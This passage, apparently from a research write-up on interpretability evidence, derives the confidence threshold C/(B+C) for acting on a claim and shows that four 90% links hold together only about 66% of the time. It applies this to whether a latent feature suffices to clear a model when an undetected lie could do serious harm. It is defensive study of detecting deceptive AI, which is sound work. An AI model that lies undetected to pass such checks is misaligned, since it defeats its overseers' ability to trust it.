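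The required confidence also depends on the cost of a mistake. If acting on a correct claim brings a benefit $B$ and acting on a wrong one does harm $C$, acting is worthwhile on average when the probability that the claim is correct exceeds

$$\frac{C}{B + C}$$

The threshold is 50% when the harm equals the benefit, and 98% when the harm is 49 times as large. A chain of four independent links, each 90% likely to hold, has only a 66% chance of holding as a whole. That could justify using the latent to choose what to read next, but not to clear a model for work in which an undetected lie could do serious harm. Mechanistic Validity's weakest-link rule would not capture the drop to 66%, because no single link is below 90%.
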